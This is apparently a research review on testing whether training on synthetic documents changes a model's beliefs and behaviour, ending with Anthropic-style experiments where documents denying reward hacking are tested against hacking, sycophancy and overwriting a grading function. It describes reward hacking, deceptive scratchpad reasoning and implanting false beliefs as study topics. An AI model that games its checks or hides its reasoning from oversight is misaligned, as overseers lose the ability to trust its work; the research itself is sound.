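The same balance can also hide a prohibition that backfires. Suppose that discussing a topic raises the log-odds of advice by 0.4 nats whatever the statements recommend, and that their direction adds or subtracts another 0.3. The log-odds then rise by 0.7 for topics where the statements recommend answering and by 0.1 for topics where they recommend refusing. The direction-adjusted effect is (0.7 − 0.1)/2 = 0.3, which looks like success in both directions, even though the model has become more likely to give the advice that the statements told it to refuse. The measure can't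 show this because it isolates the effect of direction and removes the effect of topic exposure.

The effect of 0.58 nats in Meinke and Evans has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.36. It multiplies the odds by e^0.58, or about 1.79, which raises a probability of 1% to about 1.8% and one of 50% to 64%. Even at the top of the interval, 0.94 nats, a probability of 1% rises only to 2.5%, less than the 3% in the paper's description.

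The researchers also tried adding 200 statements that correctly described what the model did in the example conversations, to see if this would teach it that such statements were reliable. The effect was 0.42 nats, again plus or minus 0.36, so the addition did not visibly help.

### Can matching words explain the effect?

A model might say "Sure" about knees only because "knee" and "answer" appeared together in the statements. Meinke and Evans examined this possibility in a second task, in which the model wrote short profiles of teachers. Each profile followed a prompt such as "Teacher from Spain:" and began with "Male" or "Female". In the 300 example profiles, 80% of teachers from European countries were male and 80% of those from African countries were female. Half of the experiments reversed this pattern. Statements about six countries missing from the examples said either that nearly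 all teachers there were women or that nearly all were men.

The researchers asked GPT-4 for 100 versions of "almost all teachers are men" and 100 of "almost no teachers are women", so the words for each sex appeared about equally often with the name of the country. If the model had only learned which words occur together, the two halves should have roughly canceled out, but they did not.

Half of these statements were clause denials. The positive effect means that "almost no teachers are women" did not link the country with women as strongly as "almost all teachers are men" linked it with men. But Meinke and Evans did not report training on either half alone, so the denials may have pushed the model toward men or had little effect.

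They also reduced the overlap between training and test words in several ways. They asked the trained models about capital cities instead of countries, so the prompt contained no country name. In separate runs, the statements mentioned only a country's large cities, and the prompt named the country. In others, they replaced "male" and "female" with words such as "men" and "woman", so the target words never appeared with the country. For Llama-2 7B, they also moved the gender after the teacher's name, so the model had to choose a man's or a woman's name before it reached either target word. The table shows the effect in nats, without the additional statements about countries in the example profiles.

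| Test | GPT-3, 0.4 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion | Llama-2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Prompt names a capital city | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Statements name only cities | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| "Male" and "female" removed from statements | 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Name comes before gender | not run | not run | 0.87 |

Every value is positive, which would not happen if the effect came only from matching words. But most are smaller than in the original task, so shared words probably explain part of the effect. In the smallest GPT-3 model, the effect almost disappeared without the exact target words.

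Size made surprisingly little difference. The largest GPT-3 model has more than 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its effect was 0.52 nats, against 0.31 for the smallest. These shifts would raise a probability of 20% to about 30% and 25%, respectively. Both Llama-2 models had larger effects, 0.99 nats for the 13B model and more for the 7B. Differences between model families may matter more than size, at least in this range.

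In a third task, the models wrote weather reports. Statements that a given month was sunny or rainy moved the log-odds by 0.34 nats, but the effect did not appear when the reports were for years that alternated between mostly sunny and mostly rainy (−0.01 ± 0.22 nats over four runs).

### What later work has added

Newer experiments have produced much larger shifts, but on simpler tests. After training on 1,000 false statements per capital city, Tian and Rizoiu's eight models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. The test sentences closely resembled the training statements, whereas in Meinke and Evans's medical task the model had to turn a statement about assistants into the first word of its own reply, against the pattern of its example conversations. Descriptions can also have more effect once further training builds on them, as Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025)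 found in *Out-of-Context Abduction* when they trained GPT-4o on descriptions of fictional chatbots.

Tian and Rizoiu's newer results also show why researchers should report the size of a shift as well as which candidate scores higher. After training on 500 false statements per fact, their smallest model still scored the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases. A test that recorded only the winner would have found no change in those 15, but the margin in favor of the truth was 0.15 nats per token, down from 18.4 after truthful training.

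These training statements affirmed false claims. Training on them shows how to measure a change in the probability the model assigns to a claim, but not how large the change would be if the documents had denied the same claims.

### Do probability scores and direct questions agree?

A researcher could ask the model whether the assistant deletes tests, but a model can fail a question about something its probabilities reflect correctly. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking models with measuring their probabilities on knowledge of language, where the right answers are clear. In one task, they compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", and also asked the models which of the two words was more likely to come next. Measuring probabilities nearly always worked as well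 as asking or better, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction.

This disadvantage shrinks in larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Comparing the sentences' probabilities gave more correct answers than asking the model when it had fewer than 70 billion parameters, and asking did better in models with 70 billion or more. Both methods were accurate, but they often disagreed about the same pair. Cohen's kappa was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, which suggests that the answers do not come from any special access to its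 own probabilities.

Probabilities can also understate what a model knows when the test text is in a style it would rarely write. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on where emphasis belongs in a sentence, as in "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR". For the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which of two sentences was better was much more accurate than comparing their probabilities. Pasternak suspected that the models seldom add emphasis unprompted, and tested this by replacing the capitals and italics with random symbols. Accuracy fell for both methods, but proportionally more for the probabilities. A researcher scoring a deletion command might get a low probability because the model writes its commands in another format.

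Asking a model directly may now be a good way to measure its beliefs about events. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's beliefs from many of its responses. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief, but in weak models it had much less. However, none of these comparisons used models that had just been trained on a disputed claim.

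Tian and Rizoiu did make that comparison, and the probabilities failed to show some false beliefs that appeared in the written answers. In one run per model, Llama-3.1-8B named the false capital in 17 answers, and in 10 of those the true capital had the higher probability. The same happened in five answers from Gemma and one from Qwen. No model named the true capital when the false one had the higher probability. The written results also varied with the prompt and the scoring rule. Llama gave the false capital for 1 of 12 countries when only replies consisting of the city name counted, for 6 when full sentences also counted, and for 11 when the prompt asked for a sentence.

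Some of these disagreements come from measuring the probabilities too early. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token's probabilities badly misrepresented the answers that chat models went on to write, especially on sensitive topics where a model might refuse. Questions about an assistant's own cheating could well be among those topics. Having the model write out its reasons first can also change the result. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) had models predict whether shoppers would respond to offers, and measured the probability of "yes" either immediately or after a written rationale. The immediate probability ranked the real outcomes better in 12 of 13 comparisons.

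The comparison is impossible for many commercial models because their developers do not release token probabilities. Song and colleagues restricted their study to open models for this reason. Even an open model's probabilities may not be usable. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) scored each answer by adding up the probabilities of several spellings of "true" and "false", but one model gave almost no probability to any of them at the start of its reply.

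## Asking the model: self-reports and tests of belief

When a developer doesn't release token probabilities, a tester has to ask the model questions and read its answers. Questions can also show whether the model uses a claim in other tasks or gives it up when someone disputes it, which a single probability doesn't show.

### Four kinds of question

Suppose a model has been trained on documents saying that the assistant never deletes failing tests. The simplest way to check whether it believes them is a multiple-choice question, such as "When a test fails, does the assistant (a) delete it or (b) repair the code?" The answers are easy to score, and the results can be very clear. When Kumar and colleagues repeated their experiment on an OLMo model, it chose the user motive described in its training documents in all 240 answers. But if the untouched model already picks (b) 97% of the time, training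 on the denial can barely raise that rate. A fictional assistant makes a better subject because the untouched model does not already favor any answer about it.

An open question, such as "What does the assistant do when a test fails?", doesn't mention deletion. A model that replies "It repairs the code and never deletes the test" has probably learned both the topic and the denial, since few models would bring up deletion unprompted. Testers often use another model to judge open answers and drop the ambiguous ones, which can hide how often a model declines to answer. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the model's training data ended, the untouched model declined 50% of the time and the trained model 20%, and the scores covered only the remaining answers. After topic-only training, "I don't know" may be the most informative reply, so testers should count it.

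A question can also presuppose the denied claim, as in "Why does the assistant delete failing tests?" A model that has learned the denial has to contradict the user to answer correctly. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) tested false beliefs with questions that presupposed the truth. A model that accepts the premise may have learned that the assistant deletes failing tests, or it may just be agreeable. Asking why the assistant never deletes them helps distinguish the two, because an agreeable model will explain that as well.

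The fourth test is a challenge from a skeptical user. In Sutradhar and Roger's version, the user first asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative sources contradict its claim. The score is the share of conversations in which the model still asserts the claim at the end. Giving in is weak evidence of disbelief, because models also abandon correct answers under pressure. The fair baseline is how often the same model abandons facts it learned in pretraining.

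### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues combined tests like these into a measure of belief depth, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. It has three parts: generality (whether the model uses the claim in related tasks), robustness (whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny and challenge), and whether the model represents the claim internally the way it represents things it already knew.

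They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, and some were egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared three ways of implanting the claims. The first was a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, and they used the most convincing of 20 candidates. The second was AlphaEdit, which directly alters the weights that link a subject to a fact about it. The third was SDF.

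One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

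With the system prompt, the model passed the generality tests but often dropped the claim under pressure. AlphaEdit did badly on almost all the tests. It needs facts in the form of a short subject and object, and a story with several parts loses its coherence when split up that way. SDF passed both sets of tests for most claims, but belief in the egregious ones was fragile. Beliefs barely weakened when a Qwen model was given up to about 1,200 tokens to think, and the model reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

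When the researchers made the 40,000 documents more varied by generating them from more distinct prompts, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the claim much more in indirect tasks. For the running example, an indirect test could ask the model to estimate how often a team that uses the assistant has to restore missing test files from backup. A low estimate would show that the model had connected the denial to its consequences.

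The original model's rating of a claim's plausibility was also a poor predictor of whether SDF would succeed. The probability it gave the false answer in a multiple-choice question was a much better predictor, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims.

### Credibility and disclaimers

Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to real, credible people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The three versions implanted the claims about equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly.

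Slocum and colleagues also tested documents labeled as false. One version of each document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and had been inserted into training data to make models believe something false. Another version added a summary of exactly which parts were false. Both notices reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. The model easily spotted the notice when shown such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, but training on these documents still taught it the more plausible claims. The forum researcher who tried disclaimers on a single claim did get a large drop in belief when a credible expert called it false, so the effect may depend on wording that Slocum and colleagues didn't test.

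One variant did stop the model from learning even the plausible claims. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt labeled the facts false but instructed the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model did not give the false answers. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model played a role but not how it ordinarily answered.

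Another test is to ask the model directly what false information it was trained on. In an SDF pipeline without the usual precautions, models sometimes named the implanted claim, but they named it about as often when asked what true information they had recently learned. Their answers were therefore evidence that topic exposure had made the topic prominent, but did not indicate whether they thought the claim was true.

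### Looking inside the model with linear probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads those numbers. It computes

P(true) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers choose w and b so that the probe separates statements they know to be true from statements they know to be false. They then apply it to the disputed claim without asking the model anything.

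Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false question-and-answer items about general knowledge. They counted a claim as believed if the probe rated the implanted version true and the original fact false. Both system prompts and SDF passed this test for most of the claims that weren't egregious. But the prompted beliefs collapsed when challenged, so passing the test isn't enough to show that a belief is deep.

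In a stricter test, researchers looked for any linear difference in how a small Llama model represented implanted falsehoods and true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims, included 20 facts they had not implanted for comparison, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics before testing it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. But a probe can distinguish false statements from true ones for reasons other than the model's disbelief. One probe seemed to respond partly to how "normal" a statement sounded, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

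Negation needs care, because a probe might respond to the word "not" instead of truth. Kumar and colleagues fitted their probe to the activations of an untouched model on statements about cities and Spanish translations, and on the negations of those statements. After document training, the probe scored the claims from each model's own documents as truer than the competing claims, and this held when they negated the claims.

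Document training can also make the probe less reliable. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that truth became less linearly separable in six models trained on false facts, but not after training on two neutral datasets. Sutradhar and Roger also found that SDF on one false fact made models worse at telling real entities from invented ones. Testers should therefore check a trained model on ordinary facts, and on made-up claims absent from the documents, before giving much weight to its answers about deleted tests.

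### Asking in both polarities

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, show how misleading a single phrasing can be. For each of 14 moral dilemmas, they asked 16 models to agree or disagree with two versions of a proposal, "They should do X" and "They should not do X". They sampled 30 answers per model for each version. A model that agrees with the first version should disagree with the second.

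The four small open models agreed with "should" 24% of the time. They disagreed with "should not" 77% of the time, which the scoring counted as support for the action. They were rejecting nearly everything. If p₀ is the rate of agreement with the positive proposal and p₁ the rate of agreement with the negative one, the quantity

p₀ + p₁ − 1

is 0 for a model that always picks one side consistently. It was −0.54 for the small open models, −0.08 for the American commercial models and +0.16 for the Chinese-made ones. A negative value means that a model says "disagree" too often, and a positive value means that it says "agree" too often.

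If the small models' pattern held for test deletion, a tester's conclusion would depend on which statement they offered. A tester who offered only "The assistant deletes failing tests" would see 76% disagreement and conclude that the model had learned the denial. One who offered only "The assistant does not delete failing tests" would see 77% disagreement and conclude that it had learned the affirmed claim.

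Rejecting a denial is also weaker than asserting the claim. Human coders read a sample of the answers and found that 39 of the 102 answers scored as support did not support the action. In 25 of those 39, the model's written reasons opposed it. Elkins and Chun tried using a language model as the coder, but it never used the categories for uncertain answers and refusals. This is a reason for people to read at least some of the answers in a belief test, especially since a model that has learned only the topic ought to be uncertain.

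### The framing of the question

A model can answer the same question differently in different settings. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where one familiar denial comes from. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in a pretraining collection similar to the one behind the OLMo 2 models, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations used for finetuning. When asked whether it was conscious, the finished 1-billion-parameter assistant said no in 23 of 25 answers. When asked for one word without hedging, it said no in 15 and yes in 9. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25.

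Šekrst also asked ten questions about inner life with several framings. The model denied having an inner life in 58.8% of its answers when the prompt contained only the question, and in 92.0% when the prompt first said that it was a system with no inner life. Without the formatting that marks user and assistant turns, the latter rate fell to 48.8%. Larger models may vary less, but the result is another reason to keep the denial out of test prompts. It also suggests asking about deleted tests both in an assistant conversation and as plain text, since a denial may appear in only one of them.

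### Models that describe what they were trained to do

The studies described so far trained models on a claim and then looked for that claim in the models' answers. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues instead trained models only on examples of a behavior and found that the models could describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of that paper's settings in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), finetuning models to choose risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to steer a conversation so that the user says a particular word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

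The models' answers fit their training 100% of the time for the gambles, 82% for the code, and 72% and 68% for the two target words in the conversation game. The researchers report no figures for untrained models, and a model could get a two-way question right half the time by guessing. There is some evidence that the models weren't guessing, though. When the researchers applied the internal change that produced accurate answers in the gambling or code setting to the other setting, only 10% to 22% of answers fit.

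These results suggest that if a model says it deletes tests, the claim is worth investigating, because the model may be describing a habit it picked up in training. A denial isn't reassuring, since documents can teach a model to recite one. A model can also fail to admit a habit it has. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that this kind of self-knowledge degrades when training ties the behavior to a trigger.

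Models predict their own behavior poorly in more ordinary conditions. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 model configurations to predict their own rates of behavior across the conditions of nine evaluations. The average correlation between prediction and behavior was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For reward hacking it was 0.02, while the average behavior of the other models predicted the same rates with a correlation of 0.89. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked at least as well as asking about "you". It also avoided a bias in which models reported rates of harmful conduct that were, on average, 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

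Blandfort and Pawar also finetuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the recorded behavior, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behavior before the training.

Questionnaires have a similar problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a correlation of only 0.09 between models' answers to 300 questions about themselves and human ratings of their conduct. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that even within a single model, there was no consistent relationship between how strongly the model agreed with a statement of preference and how it behaved in matching scenarios, and for several traits the relationship was negative.

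### Belief in the claim and propensity to act

Most of these comparisons involve models that had not just been trained on new documents. Kumar and colleagues measured both stated beliefs and conduct after such training. One of their Qwen models, trained on documents in which people use AI assistants to exploit others, scored lower than the other trained models on a questionnaire about trusting people. The researchers then gave it $10 and let it send some to a stranger, who would receive triple the amount and could return part of it. Despite its answers, the model sent more than the Qwen model without this added training did. In the OLMo version, the same training made the model send less than before, as the questionnaire would suggest.

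The Qwen models' forecasts also did not match their choices. When the other player was an AI user with a record of ten fair exchanges, the model trained on exploitative users and the model trained on helpful users both forecast a return of about $15 if they sent everything, but the first sent $3.70 and the second about $8.60. Some models also state a belief and then generalize in ways that contradict it when trained further.

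A model's answers are even weaker evidence if it was trained to give them. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for acting on a fact from its prompt without mentioning where the fact came from. They warn that optimizing a measure of belief in this way makes the measure harder to trust. The same would apply if a developer trained an assistant to say that it never deletes tests and then asked it whether it does.

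Suppose the model in the running example rejects "The assistant deletes failing tests", accepts the opposite statement, corrects a user who assumes the assistant deletes them, and holds its position when challenged. If the topic-only model does none of this, the researcher has good evidence that the documents taught the denial. To find out how often the model deletes tests, the researcher still has to give it failing tests and access to the files.

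## Documents that say an assistant never cheats, tested on cheating

In 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents saying that Claude never reward hacks, then gave the models chances to do it. They presented the work as preliminary, but it is one of the few experiments that measure how often a model cheats after training on documents that deny it cheats.

### Two fictional versions of Claude

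The researchers had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write two sets of documents. Each set described a fictional world using a short list of invented facts. Four facts in each list had counterparts in the other.

| Subject | Negated documents | Affirmative documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's aim | To fulfill the user's intent above all else | To maximize its reward above all else |
| Reward hacking | Claude never does it | Claude always does it when it has the chance |
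| Anthropic's training environments | Completely secure against it | Vulnerable to it |
| The most efficient way to get reward | Following the user's intent | Reward hacking |

The affirmative list had three more facts, all linking the pursuit of reward to hacking. One was that a model focused on reward will naturally drift into hacking. These additions made the affirmative set about 60% larger.

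The negated documents therefore mix a clause denial with a contrary portrayal, unlike the false-label text in the *research note on negated reward hacking*.

Neither set demonstrated reward hacking. A document could discuss Claude's habits at length, but none contained a transcript of Claude cheating on a task. A model can copy a demonstration, but a general statement about Claude affects the model's behavior only through out-of-context reasoning, which is harder. When Baines and colleagues replaced the demonstrations of two charter rules in their midtraining documents with the same amount of description, the documents did less to make models follow those rules.

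Hu and colleagues started with pretrained models of several sizes from an internal series, with labels such as S, L and XL, and the pretrained version of Haiku, a small Claude model outside that series. They trained each model on its set of documents for three passes. Both reasoning and hacking had changed by the first checkpoint, after about 15 million tokens. In the affirmative arm, both peaked well before the end of the first pass, possibly because of the learning-rate schedule.

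### Three chances to cheat

All three tests gave the model a scratchpad, a space to reason before answering, and told it that the scratchpad was hidden from oversight.

In the first test, another model wrote slightly leading requests that involve working with several files. One was for a list of likely donors to a political campaign, with the instruction that only the number of donors and their wealth counted. Each request came with its own description of what would count as a hack. For the donor list, this included exaggerating people's wealth or listing people with no apparent interest in donating. A classifier, here a language model given instructions for judging, then decided whether the response fit the description. Many of these descriptions have no clear boundary. For a request to describe an abstract painting in sophisticated language, for example, the hack was overly complex or pretentious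 writing, which a model could easily produce without trying to cheat.

The second test measured political flattery. A user gives personal background, such as being a 37-year-old liberal politician, and asks which of two statements about corporate profits is closer to the model's own view. After the model wrote its scratchpad, the researchers measured the probability of each answer. A classifier also checked the scratchpad for plans to please the user.

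The third test involved a rarer and more blatant hack, replacing the function that checks the answer to a simple Python problem. Comments in the grading code pointed out that this was possible. The researchers used a classifier to count attempts and ran the submitted code to see which ones worked.

### How much cheating changed

A pretrained model continues text and does not yet act as an assistant, so for the main comparison the researchers used only the first test and began each prompt with several example transcripts. All the examples were honest, and none contained reasoning about reward. The table gives the share of responses in which the classifier found a hack and the share whose scratchpad contained reasoning about maximizing reward.

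| Model and measure | Before document training | After affirmative documents | After negated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Training on the affirmative documents raised the log-odds of hacking by 0.71 in XL and 0.60 in Haiku, while training on the negated documents lowered them by 0.31 and 0.36. The affirmative documents had the larger effect even in log-odds, so the difference is not only due to a rate near zero having little room to fall. The three additional facts may account for some of it.

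The affirmative documents raised hacking in every model in the series except L, and the researchers don't know why L was different. The negated documents lowered hacking in every model except S. About 10% to 15% of S's responses were off topic or lost track of the task, both before and after document training, and the researchers suspect that this hid any effect.

The error bars are 68% confidence intervals, which extend about one standard error on each side, so they are narrower than readers may be used to. If two bars of equal width just touch, the rates differ by two standard errors of either rate but only about 1.4 standard errors of the difference, short of the customary threshold of 2. At these rates, the drop from 4.7% to 3.5% would need roughly 2,200 responses per model to reach that threshold, while the rise from 4.7% to 9.1% would need only about 260. The evidence that denials reduce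 hacking is therefore the weaker half of the result.

The post also reports no repeat runs with other seeds. The range of models partly makes up for this, because hacking would be unlikely to fall in all but one of them if the negated documents had no real effect.

### What the comparison isolates

The two sets used words related to AI and reward hacking about equally often, and far more often than Wikipedia does. Hu and colleagues designed the experiment this way so that neither document training nor topic exposure could explain a difference between the affirmative and negated models. In XL, that difference was 5.6 percentage points.

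It is harder to say how much of the drop from 4.7% to 3.5% comes from the denials, because the comparison with the untouched model doesn't control for topic exposure. Let T be the effect of everything the two sets share, including the topic and the document training itself. T plus the effect of the negated claims is −1.2 percentage points, and T plus the effect of the affirmed claims is +4.4 points. Many values of T fit these results. If T is +1, the negated claims lowered hacking by 2.2 points. If T is −1.2, they had no effect, and the drop came from training on a lot of text about reward hacking, or on a lot of synthetic text of any kind.

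The main results include no off-topic or topic-only arm from which to estimate T, and T could well be negative. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on stories in which an AI chooses well and another on stories in which it chooses badly. In conversational tests, both copies behaved at least as well as a copy without this training. The researchers suggest that both sets of stories made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the affirmative documents raised hacking, so the claims clearly mattered too, but the affirmative and denying documents could still have shared an effect that lowered hacking.

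Document training also lowered the models' scores during later reinforcement learning. A control group trained on off-topic documents would have shown whether this general decline affects the rate of hacking.

Even with those arms, the experiment couldn't show that the sentence "Claude never reward hacks" alone caused the drop. The negated documents also say that Claude serves the user's intent, that the training environments are secure, and that honest work earns the most reward, and any of these claims could reduce hacking. Training on one set with only the denial and another with only the description of Claude's good intentions would separate their effects.

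### Less cheating, more reasoning about reward

In the XL model, the negated documents lowered hacking but more than quadrupled reasoning about reward, measured on the same responses. A tester would have concluded that the documents had made the model worse or better depending on whether they read only the scratchpads or counted only the hacks.

The two rates could also mean that deliberate hacking became more common while careless exaggeration became less common. Before document training, only 0.5% of responses contained any reasoning about reward, so at least 4.2 points of the 4.7% hacking rate came from responses without it. Many of these were probably exaggerated answers to leading requests. After the negated documents, up to 2.2 points of the 3.5% hacking rate could have come from responses with such reasoning. The post doesn't report how often XL's responses contained both hacking and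 reasoning about reward. The transcripts that the researchers released for this test come from Haiku, where only 0.3% of responses contained such reasoning after the negated documents.

Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the fourth fact on the list, which brought talk of maximizing reward into some of the documents. If that is right, removing the fourth fact while keeping the denial of reward hacking should mostly eliminate the increase. They did not run this experiment.

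A simpler explanation is topic exposure, meaning that any large set of documents about reward would have the same effect, even one that takes no side. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a single subject can bias a model toward that subject even when it processes unrelated text. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after finetuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they added a scaled-up version of this difference to a finetuned model's activations, its output resembled its finetuning documents. For example, a model finetuned on false facts about cake baking and altered in this way responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about how to bake a cake.

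An AI agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the training data for 91% of the finetuned models. An agent that could only question the models, with up to 50 prompts, identified it for 39%. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data mostly removed the tilt, but it also weakened the false beliefs in some models. Hu and colleagues do not describe any such mixing, and they acknowledge that putting all the synthetic documents at the end of pretraining made the facts artificially prominent.

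The tilt that Minder and colleagues measured was usually visible only after amplification, so it need not affect ordinary answers, but it can, as it did in the S model. After training on the negated documents, the classifier flagged many of that model's scratchpads for reasoning about reward. The researchers found that these were false positives, in which the model was recalling facts from the documents instead of thinking about the request. They also checked the XL transcripts and judged the increase there to be real.

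Neither explanation alone accounts for the results in the table. If only the topic mattered, the affirmative and negated documents should have had similar effects on reasoning, but they raised its rate to 7.3% and 2.2%, respectively. If exposure to the topic were enough, or if the fourth fact reliably drew attention to reward, Haiku should have reacted too, but its rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%. Model size or some other difference between XL and Haiku evidently matters, but two models are too few to tell which.

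The fall in hacking might have the same cause as the rise in reasoning about reward. The negated documents state that the environments are secure and that honest work earns the most reward. A model that pursues reward and accepts both claims would behave honestly to earn reward, so it would have a reason to cheat once it found an environment with a security flaw. The Python test has such a flaw, described in the code's comments. However, the researchers ran that test on Haiku, in which reasoning about reward had barely risen, and not on XL.

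### What survived post-training

The researchers trained the Haiku models with minimal reinforcement learning that rewarded only answer format, so that the models' answers would be usable in all three tests. This training leaves other behavior largely unchanged, so it shows the effects of the documents at close to full strength.

The results on the invented tasks matched the earlier ones. The affirmative documents also increased deception, but the negated documents did not change it. Flattery rose after the affirmative documents and fell after the negated ones, in both the answers and the scratchpads.

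The models rarely tried to overwrite the checking function. The untouched model tried in 0.02% of cases, the affirmative model in 0.09% and the negated model in 0.01%. Only the affirmative model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. Distinguishing a rate of 0.01% from 0.02% by two standard errors would take about 120,000 responses from each model, so the test gives hardly any information about whether the denials prevented this kind of cheating.

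The researchers then replaced the minimal training with two more realistic kinds. One was supervised finetuning on example conversations. The other was reinforcement learning that rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers. They applied the reinforcement learning to the pretrained models without the supervised stage. The table shows how each kind of training affected hacking on the invented tasks.

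| Later training of the Haiku models | After affirmative documents | After negated documents |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on format only | More hacking | Less hacking |
| Supervised finetuning | Slightly more, possibly by chance | No effect |
| Reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers | Slightly more, possibly by chance | Less hacking |

Both realistic methods reduced attempts to overwrite the checking function to zero or within error of zero. They also removed the increase in deception, except in one reinforcement learning variant with an "open scratchpad". In that variant, 1.5% of the affirmative model's responses contained deceptive reasoning, compared with 0.1% without the documents.

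Both sets of documents still made models reason about reward more often after the realistic training, and the affirmative set had the larger effect. The effect was below one percentage point after supervised finetuning and after reinforcement learning with a hidden scratchpad. Models trained on the negated documents still reasoned about reward slightly more often than models without document training, even after supervised finetuning had erased the documents' effect on hacking.

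Flattery showed no clear pattern. After supervised finetuning on the mixture Anthropic used in production, neither set of documents had a significant effect. After the other methods, either the affirmative documents raised flattery or the negated ones lowered it, but the untouched models' rates also varied a lot between methods. In a repeat of the test without a scratchpad, the model had to answer at once. The negated documents still lowered the probability of the flattering answer after every variant of the realistic reinforcement learning, so the model didn't need to recite the documents to itself for them to affect its answer. After supervised finetuning, there was again no effect.

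Hu and colleagues think the documents' effects survive reinforcement learning better than supervised finetuning because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which already reflect its tendencies, while supervised finetuning trains it on answers from elsewhere. They expect the effects to weaken further in a full pipeline, which would apply both methods in sequence.

### An environment that accepts cheating

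If an effect is absent after post-training, the model may have lost what it learned from the documents, or it may only have stopped showing it. Another experiment that bears on this first finetuned the models on conversations that teach only helpfulness. Afterward, all of them rarely reasoned about reward, whatever documents they had trained on.

They then turned the invented tasks into a small reinforcement learning environment, where a grader model rewarded both the intended solution and a hack that technically met the request. All the models hacked more as a result. The models trained on the affirmative documents also reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others, so a difference that supervised finetuning had hidden reappeared. Similarly, in Berglund and colleagues' earlier work on the chatbot Pangolin, a description from earlier training led the model to a reward it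 might not have found otherwise.

The post reports a difference in the models' reasoning but not in how much they learned to hack, and it does not distinguish the negated model from the untouched one on either measure. The grader accepted honest solutions as well as hacks, so a model that had learned never to reward hack could have earned its reward honestly, but the negated model hacked more anyway.

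## Documents labeled as false, tested on behavior

The documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment denied reward hacking in their own sentences and also described honest conduct. The *research note on negated reward hacking* (2026) instead tested documents labeled as false. According to forum posts about their paper, Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that training on such documents often makes a model believe the claim, an effect called negation neglect, and that denying the claim within the sentence itself mostly avoids this. The note's researcher wanted to know whether labeled documents also teach a model how to cheat, and whether it then does.

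### The setup

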